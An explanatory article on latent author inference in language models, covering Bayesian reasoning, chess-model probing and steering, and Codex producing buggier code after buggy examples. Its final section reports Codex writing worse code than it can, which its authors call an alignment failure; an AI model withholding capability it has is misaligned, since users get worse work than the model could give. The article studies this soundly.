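# Latent author inference in language models and output quality matched to the prompt

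## What does it mean for a language model to infer its author?

In latent author inference, a language model estimates hidden traits of whoever wrote the text so far and continues the text to fit those traits. The term "latent" comes from statistics, where a latent variable is a quantity that affects the data but isn't recorded in it. For example, a chess player's rating affects the moves in a game record that lists only moves. A writer's skill, care and knowledge are latent in the same way, because they affect the text, including how many errors it contains, but are rarely stated in it.

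Author inference would explain why a language model's output tends to be better after a good prompt and worse after a poor one. OpenAI researchers reported this tendency in 2021 for Codex, a model trained on program code, which wrote buggier programs when the preceding code had bugs. The term "prompt-matched quality" describes the tendency without assuming a cause. Author inference is one of at least four competing explanations.

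### Next-token prediction, base models and assistant models

A language model takes a piece of text, called the prompt, and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. Sampling a token from those probabilities, adding it to the text and running the model again, over and over, produces a continuation. In the first phase of training, developers adjust the model on a very large collection of books, articles, code and forum threads so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) calls a model that has been through only this phase a "base model".

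An assistant model is a base model that developers have trained further to answer users. According to Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, the model usually learns to imitate example dialogues first, and later stages train it towards answers that people or other AI systems prefer. These later stages often use reinforcement learning, which rewards some outputs over others.

A base model is trained to predict the next token of existing text, whether or not that text is good. If the text contains a misspelling, a wrong date or an off-by-one error, the model is trained to predict the error too.

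### Why prediction rewards author inference

During training the model pays a penalty for each token, equal to minus the logarithm of the probability it gave that token. On average the penalty is smallest when the model's probabilities match the real frequencies: of all the texts that begin this way, what share go on with this token, and what share with that one? Now suppose that authors of several types wrote the training text, and call the type *a*. The real frequencies then obey an identity of elementary probability:

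p(continuation | prompt) = Σₐ p(continuation | a, prompt) × p(a | prompt)

Each term in the sum covers one author type *a* and multiplies two factors. The first is the probability that an author of type *a* would continue the prompt in a given way. The second is the probability, given the prompt, that the author is of type *a*. By Bayes' rule, this second factor, p(a | prompt), is proportional to p(a), the share of such authors in the training text, times p(prompt | a), the probability that such an author would have written this prompt. A model that minimizes its penalty therefore has to behave as though it estimated who is writing.

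An invented example makes the sizes concrete. Careful programmers wrote 70% of the files in some training collection, and 5% of their functions contain a bug. Careless programmers wrote the other 30%, with a bug in 40% of functions. Each file has one author, and within a file the bugs fall independently. The ideal predictor then gives these chances that the next function has a bug:

| Functions already in the prompt | Probability that the author is careless | Predicted bug rate for the next function |
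|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 15.5% |
| Three correct | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| Two correct, one buggy | 57.8% | 25.2% |
| Three buggy | 99.5% | 39.8% |

The first row is the population average, 0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 40%. For the last row, a careful author produces three consecutive bugs with probability 0.05³ and a careless one with probability 0.40³. Weighting these by 70% and 30% puts almost all the probability on the careless author.

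A buggy function is stronger evidence about the author than a correct one. It multiplies the odds that the author is careless by eight (40% over 5%), while a correct function multiplies them by about 0.63 (60% over 95%), because careless programmers also get most of their functions right. One bug therefore outweighs several correct functions.

Inferring the author modestly reduces a model's prediction loss. For files that open with three buggy functions, a predictor that ignored the opening and kept to 15.5% would have an average loss of 1.22 bits on whether the fourth function has a bug, while one that used the opening would average 0.97 bits. Training on billions of such cases pushes the model toward using the opening.

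What about an empty prompt? Here the predicted rate is 15.5%, three times that of the careful programmers, although they wrote most of the collection and the ideal predictor contains a full account of how they write. With no evidence it samples from everybody. A long run of correct functions brings the rate down towards 5% and never below it, so the better group sets the limit. (All of this concerns continuations drawn in proportion to their probability. A user who always took the single most probable outcome would get a correct function in every row of the table, because no rate there passes 50%.)

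In *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) start from the same identity, with "concept" in place of "author type". They wanted to know why a model trained only on prediction can pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. They proposed that each training document has a hidden property running through all its sentences, which a model must infer to continue the document coherently. In their account, a model given a prompt made of examples infers what the examples share. They proved that an ideal predictor settles on the right concept as examples accumulate, if that concept differs enough from the alternatives. The proof covers an artificial family of documents and, as *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, does not cover arbitrary prompts in ordinary language.

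Coin flips allow a direct check of how well real models follow the formula, since anyone can compute the right answer, and the set-up closely resembles the bug-rate example. Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) found in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* that every model they tried was initially biased towards heads. Base models kept giving heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80% even when the prompt stated a different rate. When shown a series of flips, the models moved towards the observed rate, much as Bayes' rule prescribes but with extra weight on recent flips. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested seven assistant models in *BayesBench* and found that the small ones moved too little and the large ones often moved too far.

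Language models do worse on stricter tests of whether they follow Bayes' rule. A Bayesian predictor's forecast should not drift, on average, when the predictor first generates further data for itself. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, found that the forecasts of Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did drift in certain settings. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, found that models generally break Bayes' rule when they update in context without a reasoning stage, while modern reasoning models can compute the correct result exactly on problems that have one. Author inference, however, concerns the posterior implicit in the next-token probabilities, not one worked out in writing. The formula is best read as a guide to the direction in which a prompt should shift the output, since its exact values apply to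 an ideal predictor.

The formula also doesn't specify how a network computes its predictions. In the bug example, the prediction depends only on how many functions the prompt contains and how many of them are buggy. A network that counted bugs and looked up the next rate would therefore predict exactly as well as one that internally represented a careless programmer. Telling the two apart requires examining the network's internals.

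### Andreas's incoherent encyclopedia

The simplest experiment that examined a model's internals is a toy one in Andreas (2022), *Language Models as Agent Models*. It uses a world described by a list of propositions, such as that cats are mammals or that elephants are not small. Type A authors believe one set of these propositions, type B authors believe a different set, and type O authors believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Equal numbers of each type write an encyclopedia, but each article has a single author, who includes only propositions they believe. Each article by a type A or type B author is therefore consistent, although the encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself.

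Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and used them to train a small LSTM, an older type of neural network that reads text one token at a time and carries a running internal state. The articles had start and end markers but no author labels. He then had the network generate new articles. Of these, 31% contained only A-type beliefs, 33% contained only B-type beliefs, and 36% mixed the two, as only an O-type author would.

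Those figures are close to a third each, which is the mix in the training data. A network that had learned only how common each proposition is in the encyclopedia overall would have drawn half its propositions from A's set, if the two sets are the same size and do not overlap. About one in a thousand of its ten-proposition articles would then have stayed inside A's set, but nearly a third did. The network kept to one author's beliefs within each article but switched authors between articles, so it had no beliefs of its own in any useful sense.

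Andreas then examined the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. He trained a probe, a simple classifier that predicts a property from the activations, to identify the author's type. Using the activations at the fifth token of an article, the probe was 98% accurate on articles it had not seen. That is about the best possible accuracy if each proposition is one token and the sets are again equal and separate. One in sixteen O-type authors will by chance open with five propositions from the same set, and no reader could yet recognize them as O-type, which limits accuracy to 97.9%.

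A successful probe shows that a model contains information about the author, but not that the model uses it. Laubrock gave German texts to six base models and their assistant versions and asked whether a human or an AI had written each one. Probes separated the two kinds well, but the models' own answers did not, and often ranked the texts in reverse. Samanta and colleagues found a milder form of this problem with film ratings. Larger models were better at working out which of four types of viewer had given a set of ratings, but this did not reliably make them better at predicting that viewer's next rating. In terms of the formula, a model can have a decent p(a | prompt) and still fail to use it in the continuation.

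Showing that a model uses information about the author requires an intervention. In steering, a researcher adds a vector to the model's activations and checks whether the output changes as expected. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) compute this vector by subtracting the average activations over texts that lack a trait from the average over texts that display it. They treat text in the prompt as evidence about *a* and steering as a change in the prior p(a), the weight each type had before any evidence came in. Andreas instead set the network's starting state to the average state over A-type articles. The network then wrote A-type propositions in 89% of samples and O-type propositions in the rest, so the information about the author affected its output.

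The experiment shows that training on prediction alone, without author labels, can produce a network that tracks who is writing and writes accordingly. It does not show that a large model trained on the web does the same, and Andreas says that real models do not infer such states so cleanly. The simulated authors listed facts at random, whereas people write for a purpose and hold beliefs that no list would capture. There were also only three types of author, and articles differed only by type, so there was no way to tell from the data whether the network had learned to infer the author's type or to recognize a kind of article. In web text, author and kind of document are less closely matched, since the same person may write both legal briefs and forum posts. The types also differed in belief but not in skill, so more evidence is needed to extend the result from belief to quality.

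Some of Andreas's evidence from real text comes from a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained an LSTM on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. A single unit in the network tracked whether the reviewer was pleased, and it predicted whether a rating was good or bad with 92% accuracy. Fixing that unit at a high or low value made the network write favorable or hostile reviews. A reviewer's attitude is also a latent variable, but it is easy to infer because most sentences in a review reveal it.

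Skill is harder to infer, and inferring it helps prediction only if skill in one part of an author's writing tends to go with skill in other parts. Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023) illustrate this with synthetic arithmetic data in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*. Each operator had a true and a false meaning, and named agents wrote equations using one or the other. In one version, some agents were mostly right about every operator and others were mostly wrong. Joshi and colleagues call such a cluster of agents with shared traits a persona. In the other version, each agent was right about a different group of operators, so no agent was reliable overall. Probes could predict whether the trained network would answer correctly in the first version, but did so less reliably in the second. By the same reasoning, tidy comments from the invented programmers can lower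 the expected bug rate only if, in the training text, people who write tidy comments also write fewer bugs.

### Four explanations of prompt-matched quality

Author inference is possible in principle and fits the training objective, but that does not show that it happens whenever a poor prompt gets a poor result.

When a language model infers its author, the quality of the prompt carries over to subjects the prompt didn't mention. Suppose someone asks a base model to finish a letter to a landlord, and the first paragraph confuses the deposit with the last month's rent and cites a law that does not exist. The model then writes a second paragraph that gets the notice period wrong. The prompt didn't mention notice periods, but a person who makes the first two mistakes is likely to make the third.

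A model can continue a surface pattern by repeating a regularity visible on the page, without estimating who wrote the text. Given a shopping list that reads "apple's, pear's, plum's", the model can add "banana's". If a recipe has "than" for "then" in each of its first four steps, the model can repeat the error in step five.

Sometimes the prompt doesn't contain what the task needs. If someone dictates "which of these can I not freeze?" and the phone drops the "not", a correct answer to the question the model receives will be wrong for the user's purpose. Prompts that are intact but unlike anything in training belong in the same category. Xie and colleagues noted that even a clean list of examples is unusual in this way, because a biography that says "Albert Einstein was German" would go on to his profession, whereas the next item in the list is about Mahatma Gandhi. In their analysis, this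 mismatch acts as noise that the evidence in the examples has to outweigh.

Finally, accommodation is when an assistant adjusts its answer to the reader it takes the user to be. For example, a child asks in a child's words why the sky is blue and gets three short sentences that don't mention wavelengths. A physicist would rate that answer poorly, though it may be the right one to give. An assistant can also adjust its tone. When Samanta and colleagues had simulated users describe a quarrel, the models gave more reassurance to users who conceded fault and more sympathy to those who defended themselves, although the way users described the quarrel may not have changed the final verdict much.

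More than one of these explanations can apply at once. A misspelled, rambling question about a child's fever might get a weaker answer because the misspellings hide the name of the medicine, because the model leaves out detail for a reader it infers has little education, and because rambling questions on the web tend to appear next to bad advice. Separating these causes requires experiments that vary one and hold the others constant. The cause also affects how much correcting the text helps. Restoring the dropped "not" fully fixes the dictated question, but correcting the spelling in the letter to the landlord would leave its muddled reasoning, and so most of the evidence about its author, in place.

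### One writer or two

In plain continuation, the person who wrote the prompt is also the supposed writer of the output, so the formula applies unchanged. The half-finished letter to the landlord has one author, and every error in its first paragraph is direct evidence about how the second would be written.

A chat has two writers, the user and the assistant. As Marks and colleagues describe the format, the model receives a dialogue with labeled turns and produces the text of the assistant's next turn. The model therefore needs to infer what type of writer the assistant is, while the user's spelling is direct evidence only about the user. That spelling can still affect the reply indirectly, because certain kinds of questioner meet certain kinds of answerer in the training text. For example, a careless question on a forum may tend to draw careless replies. The strength of this link depends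 on the training text, and later training as an assistant may weaken or replace it. The assistant's own earlier turns, however, are direct evidence about the writer of its next turn.

A result from Joshi and colleagues suggests that the longer route has some effect. They asked Alpaca, an early assistant model, questions that invite popular misconceptions, and trained a probe on its activations as it processed each question. The probe predicted whether the coming answer would be truthful better than chance, with an F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of about 65%. Since the answer did not yet exist, the probe must have relied on something about the question, and Joshi and colleagues suppose this was its style or a false assumption built into it. If it was style, the model may have been linking a kind of asker to a kind of answerer. A false assumption is closer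 to damaged input, because it misleads even a competent reader who takes the question at face value.

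## What do chess models show about inferring a player's skill?

Chess offers two measurements that ordinary writing lacks. Players have numerical ratings, so an experimenter knows how skilled the author of a game was, and chess programs stronger than any human can grade every move. Most ratings follow the Elo system, in which a win raises a player's rating and a loss lowers it, by an amount that depends on the opponent's rating. The scale runs from about 500 for beginners to 3000 for top professionals, according to *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024). A player rated d points above an opponent has an expected score of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) per game, counting a win as 1 and a draw as half. A 200-point lead gives an expected score of 76%. The strongest model in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) was rated just over 600 points above one rival, which corresponds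 to an expected score of 97%.

People record chess games as text, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". Continuing such a string poses the same problem for a language model as continuing buggy functions, except that the hidden trait is the player's rating instead of the programmer's carefulness. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) describes a system that infers skill explicitly, using a separate small language model for each skill group. Given a game, the system adds up each model's prediction penalty over the moves, then uses the model with the lowest total to predict the next move. If the groups are equally common, that model's group is the most probable one under Bayes' rule, although an ideal predictor would weigh all the groups instead of choosing one. This leaves open whether a single network does something equivalent when it learns from everybody's games and never sees a rating.

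### Reading skill from the moves

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two networks on the text of 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The networks had 25 million and 50 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which is tiny by current standards. Each learned to predict the next character in a game from the characters before it, without being given the rules, a picture of the board or the players' ratings. The larger network still made legal moves 99.8% of the time. In a sample of 100 of its games, every one had departed from the training data by the tenth turn, so it wasn't reciting memorized games.

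Lichess stores the players' ratings with each game, and Karvonen used them to train a probe to distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, based on the network's activations between turns 25 and 35. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network. The same kind of probe reached 69.3% on an untrained network with random parameters, so training added about 21 percentage points. A probe on an untrained network can beat chance because even random activations depend on the characters in the game record, and some of those characters correlate with skill.

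The wide gap between the two groups made the task easier. When Karvonen used a probe to predict the exact rating of the player with the white pieces, its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for an untrained network. Most players in the data were rated between 1550 and 1900, so a probe with very little information about skill could still give a fairly close estimate. In an earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation* (2024), Karvonen also acknowledged that the probe might be detecting a feature that mostly correlates with skill. For instance, if the network tracked how many pieces each side had left hanging, the probe could estimate skill largely from that count.

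The layers where the probes worked best hint at how the network uses the information. Probes that read the contents of each square worked best about three quarters of the way through the larger network, while the skill probe worked best at the very end. Karvonen suggests that the network works out the board and a range of possible moves while separately estimating skill. The estimate would then affect which move it picks, though probes alone can't confirm this account.

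### Adding and subtracting skill

Karvonen tested whether skill information affects the networks' moves by steering them with a skill vector. The vector has 512 numbers for each layer, calculated as the average activation over 2,000 games by strong players minus the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding a small multiple of it to the activations should make the network predict a stronger player's moves, and subtracting it should make the network predict a weaker player's.

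The opponent was Stockfish, a leading chess program, at its lowest setting, which plays at a rating of about 1300. Each network played 5,000 games under each condition. Some games began from the normal starting position and others after 20 random moves. The win rates in the table count a draw as half a win.

| Network and starting board | Unmodified | Skill added | Skill subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
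| 50 million parameters, normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| 25 million parameters, normal | 49.6% | 54.8% | 5.5% |
| 50 million parameters, 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |
| 25 million parameters, 20 random moves | 15.7% | 31.3% | 3.6% |

From the normal position, subtracting the vector cut the larger network's win rate from 69.6% to 11.9%. By the Elo formula, that is a fall of about 500 points, from roughly 1440 to 950. Almost any damage to a network will make it play worse, which weakens this evidence. Karvonen checked that over 98% of moves stayed legal, but at 98%, a 40-move game would probably include an illegal move. He also reports no comparison with a random vector of the same size.

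Adding the vector is the stricter test, since arbitrary interference rarely improves play. The gain from the normal position was only 2.7 points, and part of that may be luck, because Karvonen tried several settings and reported the best. He points out that the average training game was at a level of 1,690, above what the network could manage. If a network already plays as well as it can, predicting a better player won't improve its play.

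Absolute ratings for such a small network deserve little weight. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) reports a retest in which Karvonen's model performed at about 2000 as white but lost every game as black, for an overall rating of 1301. Karvonen rated his best model at about 1500. Comparisons between steered and unsteered play are more informative because the network, opponent and scoring stay fixed.

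### Weak players or strange boards?

The games that began with random moves are the closest thing in chess to a poor prompt. In these games, the larger network's win rate fell from 69.6% to 16.7%. Karvonen attributes the drop to author inference. Strong players don't open with 20 random moves, so a network trained to predict moves should predict more bad play. The skill probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 such games as low-skill. Adding the skill vector raised the win rate to 43.2%, recovering half of the loss.

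One of two rival explanations is that the boards are harder to win from. Random moves by both sides favor neither side on average, so lopsided positions alone should pull a 69.6% score towards 50%, not down to 16.7%. Messy positions might still favor a program that calculates ahead over a network that doesn't. But the steered network faced the same opponent on the same kind of board and did 2.6 times as well, so difficulty can't explain the part of the drop that steering recovered.

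The other rival explanation, damaged input, is more serious. The network was trained on real games, and no real game looks like this. In terms of Bayes' rule, 20 random moves are improbable for every type of player, though less so for weak ones. The opening is therefore both evidence of weakness and a kind of text that was very rare in the network's training data. The 99.4% figure doesn't separate the two explanations, because the probe can only output "low" or "high" and was trained on ordinary games. Activations for any strange game might fall on the low side.

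The steering result is better evidence. Karvonen computed the skill vector from ordinary games, so it contains no information about where the pieces stand on a strange board and could hardly have corrected a faulty representation of one. The network must already have had some ability on those boards that it wasn't using. That supports author inference, though the vector may do something more general than change an estimate of who is playing. Siu and Istead (2026) found in *UniMaia* that stronger players' moves are generally easier to predict, so a vector pointing towards strong players might work partly by steering the network towards safe, common moves.

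The vector recovers only half of the loss on random-start games. In the post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, Karvonen says it is hard to tell whether the network generalizes poorly to unfamiliar games or whether a better vector would have recovered more. Running the board probes on the random-start games would be a useful check, since their published accuracy of 99.6% of squares is for ordinary games. Even at that accuracy, if the errors were independent, about 23% of boards would have at least one misread square out of 64, and a single misplaced piece can lose a game.

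Another way to control for the difficulty of the board is to keep the position identical and change only the moves that led to it. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, did this with GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model trained to follow instructions that also plays decent chess when given a game record to continue. He took tactical puzzles from real games and used a program to find a different legal sequence of moves leading to each position. These sequences were absurd. In one, a player lets a pawn take the queen while working to promote a pawn to a knight, and then gives the knight away. The model solved about half as many puzzles after the absurd sequences as after the original moves.

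Since the pieces stood on the same squares, the puzzles were equally hard. Carlini offers two explanations and doesn't choose between them. The model may have inferred that the players were weak and predicted weak moves, or the confusing record may have made it harder for the model to track where the pieces were. He didn't steer the model or examine its activations, so he has no measurement comparable to Karvonen's, in which steering recovered half of the lost performance.

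The model's training data also affects which explanation is more plausible. Willison (2024) quotes a statement by OpenAI that GPT-4's pretraining data included only games by players rated 1800 or higher. The statement doesn't cover GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, but if the same filter applied, that model had few games from which to learn how weak players continue, and confusion about the board is the more likely explanation. A cleaner experiment would use positions that weak and strong players both reach by ordinary moves, so that neither version of the prompt is strange.

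### What a model knows when it plays badly

Karvonen's networks had to infer skill. Other chess models receive the rating as an input, which removes the inference and leaves the simpler question of what happens inside a network when it predicts a weak player. Allie, the model in *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, receives a blend of a "weak" and a "strong" token, so a rating of 1500 is represented as 60% weak and 40% strong. Maia-2 sorts ratings into 11 categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above. It isn't a language model in the usual sense, because it receives the position directly instead of a string of moves, but it also aims to predict what a person would play, including mistakes.

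Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Dumb*, asked whether Maia-2 lacks knowledge when it is given a low player rating, or has the knowledge and doesn't use it. They collected about 1.15 million positions in which Maia-2 predicted a blunder (a move that lowers winning chances by at least ten percentage points) at the lowest rating, then switched to the best move at some higher rating and predicted it at every rating above that. The position and the network's parameters stayed the same, so only the stated rating could have caused the change.

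To measure knowledge, Jiao and colleagues wrote exact definitions of 172 chess concepts. Most concern threats to particular squares, such as whether a piece on e5 has more attackers than defenders. Others cover forks (one piece attacking two), pins, open files and king safety. The researchers trained probes to read each concept from Maia-2's activations at each rating, on sets where half the positions contained the concept. Average accuracy was about 96% at every rating. Probes trained at the highest rating still reached about 93% on activations at the lowest, without retraining.

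So when Maia-2 is set to predict a beginner's move, it still represents the attack on the knight. This makes sense because the model uses the same parameters for all ratings, and information about the threat helps predict even a beginner's move, since beginners notice some threats and miss others. The design also makes the result less surprising. The first stage of the network processes the board without the rating, which enters afterwards and changes how the network combines the features it has extracted.

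A concept can be detectable in a model's activations without the model using it to choose moves, so Jiao and colleagues also tried to recover good moves from the low-rating activations. They froze the whole network except its output layer, which turns the final activations into move probabilities and holds 8.2% of the parameters. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they retrained that layer to give the best move, then tested it on new positions involving the same concept.

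They also tried steering Maia-2 by amplifying the features that went with each concept, leaving the model's parameters unchanged. They found these features with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a long list of features, few of which are active at once. As a control, they amplified random features. The table shows how often the model picked the best move.

| Rating given to Maia-2 | Unmodified | Random features amplified | Concept features amplified | Output layer retrained |
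|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The rise from 14.4% to 82.8% shows that activations produced for a weak player contain enough information to pick the strong move, because an output layer can only reweight what it receives. To check whether the new layer had merely learned to decode low-rating activations as a special case, Jiao and colleagues retrained it on activations from the highest rating alone. It still reached 80.0% in the lowest band. They also tested each retrained layer on positions involving other concepts. From the second band upwards, these layers did worse on average than the unmodified model, so the retraining hadn't produced a better player in general.

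That failure on other concepts also limits what the 82.8% means. Jiao and colleagues chose positions where the best move always dealt with the concept. A layer trained for threats to a piece on e5 could do well by learning to rescue whatever stands there, but a player in a real game also has to judge when to ignore the threat. The training also supplied the right answers, so the result shows that someone who knows the right moves can extract them from the activations. It does not show that Maia-2 was about to play them.

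The choice of positions exaggerates the size of the effect too. The set includes only positions that the unmodified model gets wrong at the lowest rating and right at the highest. This excludes positions it gets wrong at every rating, which may well be the ones where it lacks knowledge. The concepts are also limited to what anyone can see on the current board. They don't include planning several moves ahead, which may be where strong players differ most from weak ones.

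Feature steering avoids one of these problems because it changes no parameters and involves no direct training on the right moves, although Jiao and colleagues did use those moves to choose how many features to amplify and by how much. Steering had a weaker effect, with a result of 42.7% in the lowest band, but random features gave only 16.3%. The concept features therefore influence the choice of move, and amplifying them makes the model respond to threats that it otherwise doesn't respond to. Probe accuracy for the concepts changed by less than one percentage point.

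All of these results bear on whether a model acts on what it encodes. Karvonen showed that his network used the board state that the probes could read. He erased a piece that the network was about to move from its activations, and 92% of the larger network's next moves were then legal on a board without that piece, against 40.5% with no edit. Laubrock's models, by contrast, gave answers that didn't reflect what they encoded. Maia-2 falls between the two, because the stated rating governs how much a threat affects its move. Its bad moves are therefore poor evidence of what it encodes, which matters to anyone who uses such a model as a simulated student.

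Jiao and colleagues don't claim that language models work the same way, or to have found where in Maia-2 the rating affects the choice of move. But their result makes Karvonen's interpretation of the random openings more plausible. A network can produce weak moves while keeping most of what it needs for strong ones. His skill vector recovered half of the win rate, as we would expect if that had happened.

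### Ratings written in the game record

A language model can also receive the rating as text, because game records often begin with a header that gives the players' names and ratings. This header acts as a quality label for chess. If a model has learned what it implies, a high rating should lead to better moves than a low one. But the header can conflict with the moves below it. Carlini's usual prompt named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen, with ratings of 2900 and 2800. Under that header he entered the Bongcloud, a joke opening in which White brings out the king on the second move. GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct answered with the same joke, one of the worst replies available, so the moves outweighed the ratings. The model may have inferred the type of game rather than the players' skill, since Carlsen himself has played this exchange against another top player.

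Carlini says the ratings in his header helped "not that much", and that he ran no controlled comparison. Siu and Istead gave the same model a header with the players' real ratings and the time limits, and had it predict moves from human games. On a set of fast games, it did about as well as models built to predict human play, matching the human move 55.0% of the time, compared with 56.4% for Allie and 52.3% for Maia-2. But the experiment doesn't show whether the model used the header, because a model that ignored it and judged the players from their moves might have done equally well.

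*ChessGPT* (2023) tests this more directly. Its base model, with about 3 billion parameters, was trained on chess games with their headers and on chess books, forums and blogs. The prompts asked for a move at a stated level, and each move was scored by how often it had led to wins in real games, with random moves scoring about 50. The model scored 59.4 when the stated rating was 700–1000, 58.9 and 59.6 at the two levels between, and 59.8 at 2700–3000. Each figure has a margin of about one point, so there is no sign that the rating made a difference. *ChessGPT* suggests that the model had learned one average way to play, and that its training put too little emphasis on the header.

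A network can still learn to use a rating given in words. Siu and Istead built UniMaia to do this by attaching a text reader to a strong chess network and leaving that network's parameters unchanged. They trained the attachment on human games paired with descriptions of the players. As the rating in the prompt rises, UniMaia's preferences among moves shift gradually, though somewhat unevenly in openings where many moves are reasonable. Small changes in wording can also alter its play noticeably.

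UniMaia's control over skill becomes unreliable at ratings far below those in its training data, which contained no players rated below 600 because Lichess allowed no lower rating for years. When the prompt asks for a player far below that, the moves partly improve again. Siu and Istead attribute this to the strong underlying network, whose better play returns where the training data has no examples of such weak players.

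## Does buggy code in the prompt lead to buggier code?

A computer can grade a program as objectively as a chess move, by running it on inputs whose right answers are known. Code also avoids a weakness of the chess experiments, whose poor prompts did not resemble real games. Public code contains many bugs, so an experimenter can write a buggy prompt that still resembles the text a model was trained on.

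OpenAI built Codex by taking GPT language models of up to 12 billion parameters and training them further on 159 gigabytes of Python from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021, *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*). The further training was still next-token prediction, so Codex counts as a base model. The researchers tested it on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems they wrote. Each problem gives a function's name and a docstring, which describes in English what the function should do, usually with a few sample results. The model writes the function, which is then run through a set of tests to check whether it works. The usual score, pass@1, is the share of problems solved with one sampled program each. The largest Codex model scored 28.8%.

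### The Codex test

To test the effect of buggy code in the prompt, Chen and colleagues wrote a subtly buggy solution to each of 30 HumanEval problems. They then put three solved problems before a new one, choosing the three at random from the 30 and always excluding the problem to be solved. The three solutions were all correct in one condition and all buggy in another. A third condition had no solved problems, and a fourth kept the buggy solutions but added a comment before the new problem with the instruction to "write correct code even if the previous code contains bugs". They tested Codex models of several sizes on 158 HumanEval problems.

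In a sample prompt, one buggy function is meant to list the planets between two given planets, but it returns nothing if the first is farther from the Sun than the second. Another is meant to sort the letters within each word of a sentence, but it splits the sentence at underscores instead of spaces, so it sorts all the letters together. A third has a more obvious bug. As printed, it lacks half of a conditional expression and would not run.

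Codex wrote correct code less often after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. An instruction to write correct code helped a little but did not close the gap. Codex also did significantly worse with no examples than with correct ones. Chen and colleagues published these results as curves without a table of values, so the direction of each effect is clearer than its size.

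The result is more informative because Chen and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 0.2, which raises each token's probability to the fifth power and rescales, strongly favoring the most likely token. Suppose a bug depends on one token, and the model gives the wrong token a probability of 39.8%, the bug rate that the ideal predictor reached after three buggy functions in the invented example. At a temperature of 0.2, the model would write that token only about 11% of the time. A drop measured at this temperature therefore comes mostly from wrong choices to which the model gives a large share of the probability.

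As a test of author inference, this comes close to the invented example of careful and careless programmers, with three functions by one author and then a fourth. The new docstring is intact, so the prompt still has all the information the task needs. Literal copying can't explain much either. A mistake about the order of planets, for example, can't be copied into a function that looks for vowels, so the model has to make a new mistake to fail the new problem.

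Codex could also have been copying a more abstract pattern. All three examples consist of a docstring followed by a function that does something else, and a model could continue that pattern without inferring anything about the programmer. The kinds of mistakes Codex made could help distinguish these explanations, but the evaluation counted only passes and failures. A model imitating a careless author would make the usual range of slips, while one that had picked up a rule such as "mishandle one of the cases" would make similar mistakes each time.

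The comparison also has no neutral baseline. Besides suggesting a competent author, correct examples show the layout of HumanEval problems and the sort of solution expected, which could raise the score by itself. Part of the gap between correct and buggy examples may therefore come from this extra help. Codex's weaker performance with no examples fits the earlier point that an ideal predictor with no evidence about the author samples from all authors, but it could also occur because examples make the task clearer.

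The instruction's weak effect is easier to explain. A base model treats the instruction as one more line in the file. In public code, when a programmer comments that the code above has bugs, the code below probably has bugs too. An assistant model might respond quite differently.

The gap in percentage points can grow with model size simply because larger models score higher. Given only the docstring, the 300-million-parameter Codex solved 13.2% of HumanEval, against 28.8% for the largest. If buggy examples halved every model's score, the first would lose 6.6 points and the second 14.4, although both were equally sensitive to the prompt. Chen and colleagues expected the problem to persist and probably worsen with more data, parameters and training time. The growing gap matters to users whatever its cause, because it measures how much correct code they miss, but it is much weaker as evidence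 that larger models match the prompt more closely.

### Is it misalignment to continue buggy code with buggy code?

Chen and colleagues called the result an alignment failure, meaning that the model's behavior departed from what its user wanted. They distinguished this from incompetence, since a misaligned model is able to write a correct function but doesn't.

Under their definition, a model that produces output B when the user would prefer A is misaligned if it can produce A and can tell situations in which the user wants A from those in which the user wants B. They counted a hidden ability as a capability if a better prompt, a little further training or a direct change to the network can bring it out, or if the model solves some other task that requires it.

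They supported the first part by pointing to the better code that Codex wrote after correct examples. For the second, they assumed that a little further training would teach Codex to recognize the instruction to write correct code. That is very likely true, but they didn't test it. The second condition also excludes very few language models, because almost any of them could learn to detect a fixed sentence.

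A more serious objection to the first part is that Codex's success after correct examples does not prove that it could have succeeded after buggy ones. If the buggy prompts were unlike anything in its training data, they may simply have disrupted it, as the absurd move sequences may have disrupted Carlini's chess model. Chen and colleagues raised this objection themselves but thought it unlikely to matter much, because GitHub contains plenty of poor code and they had designed the bugs to be common ones, such as loops that stop one step early or single mistyped characters.

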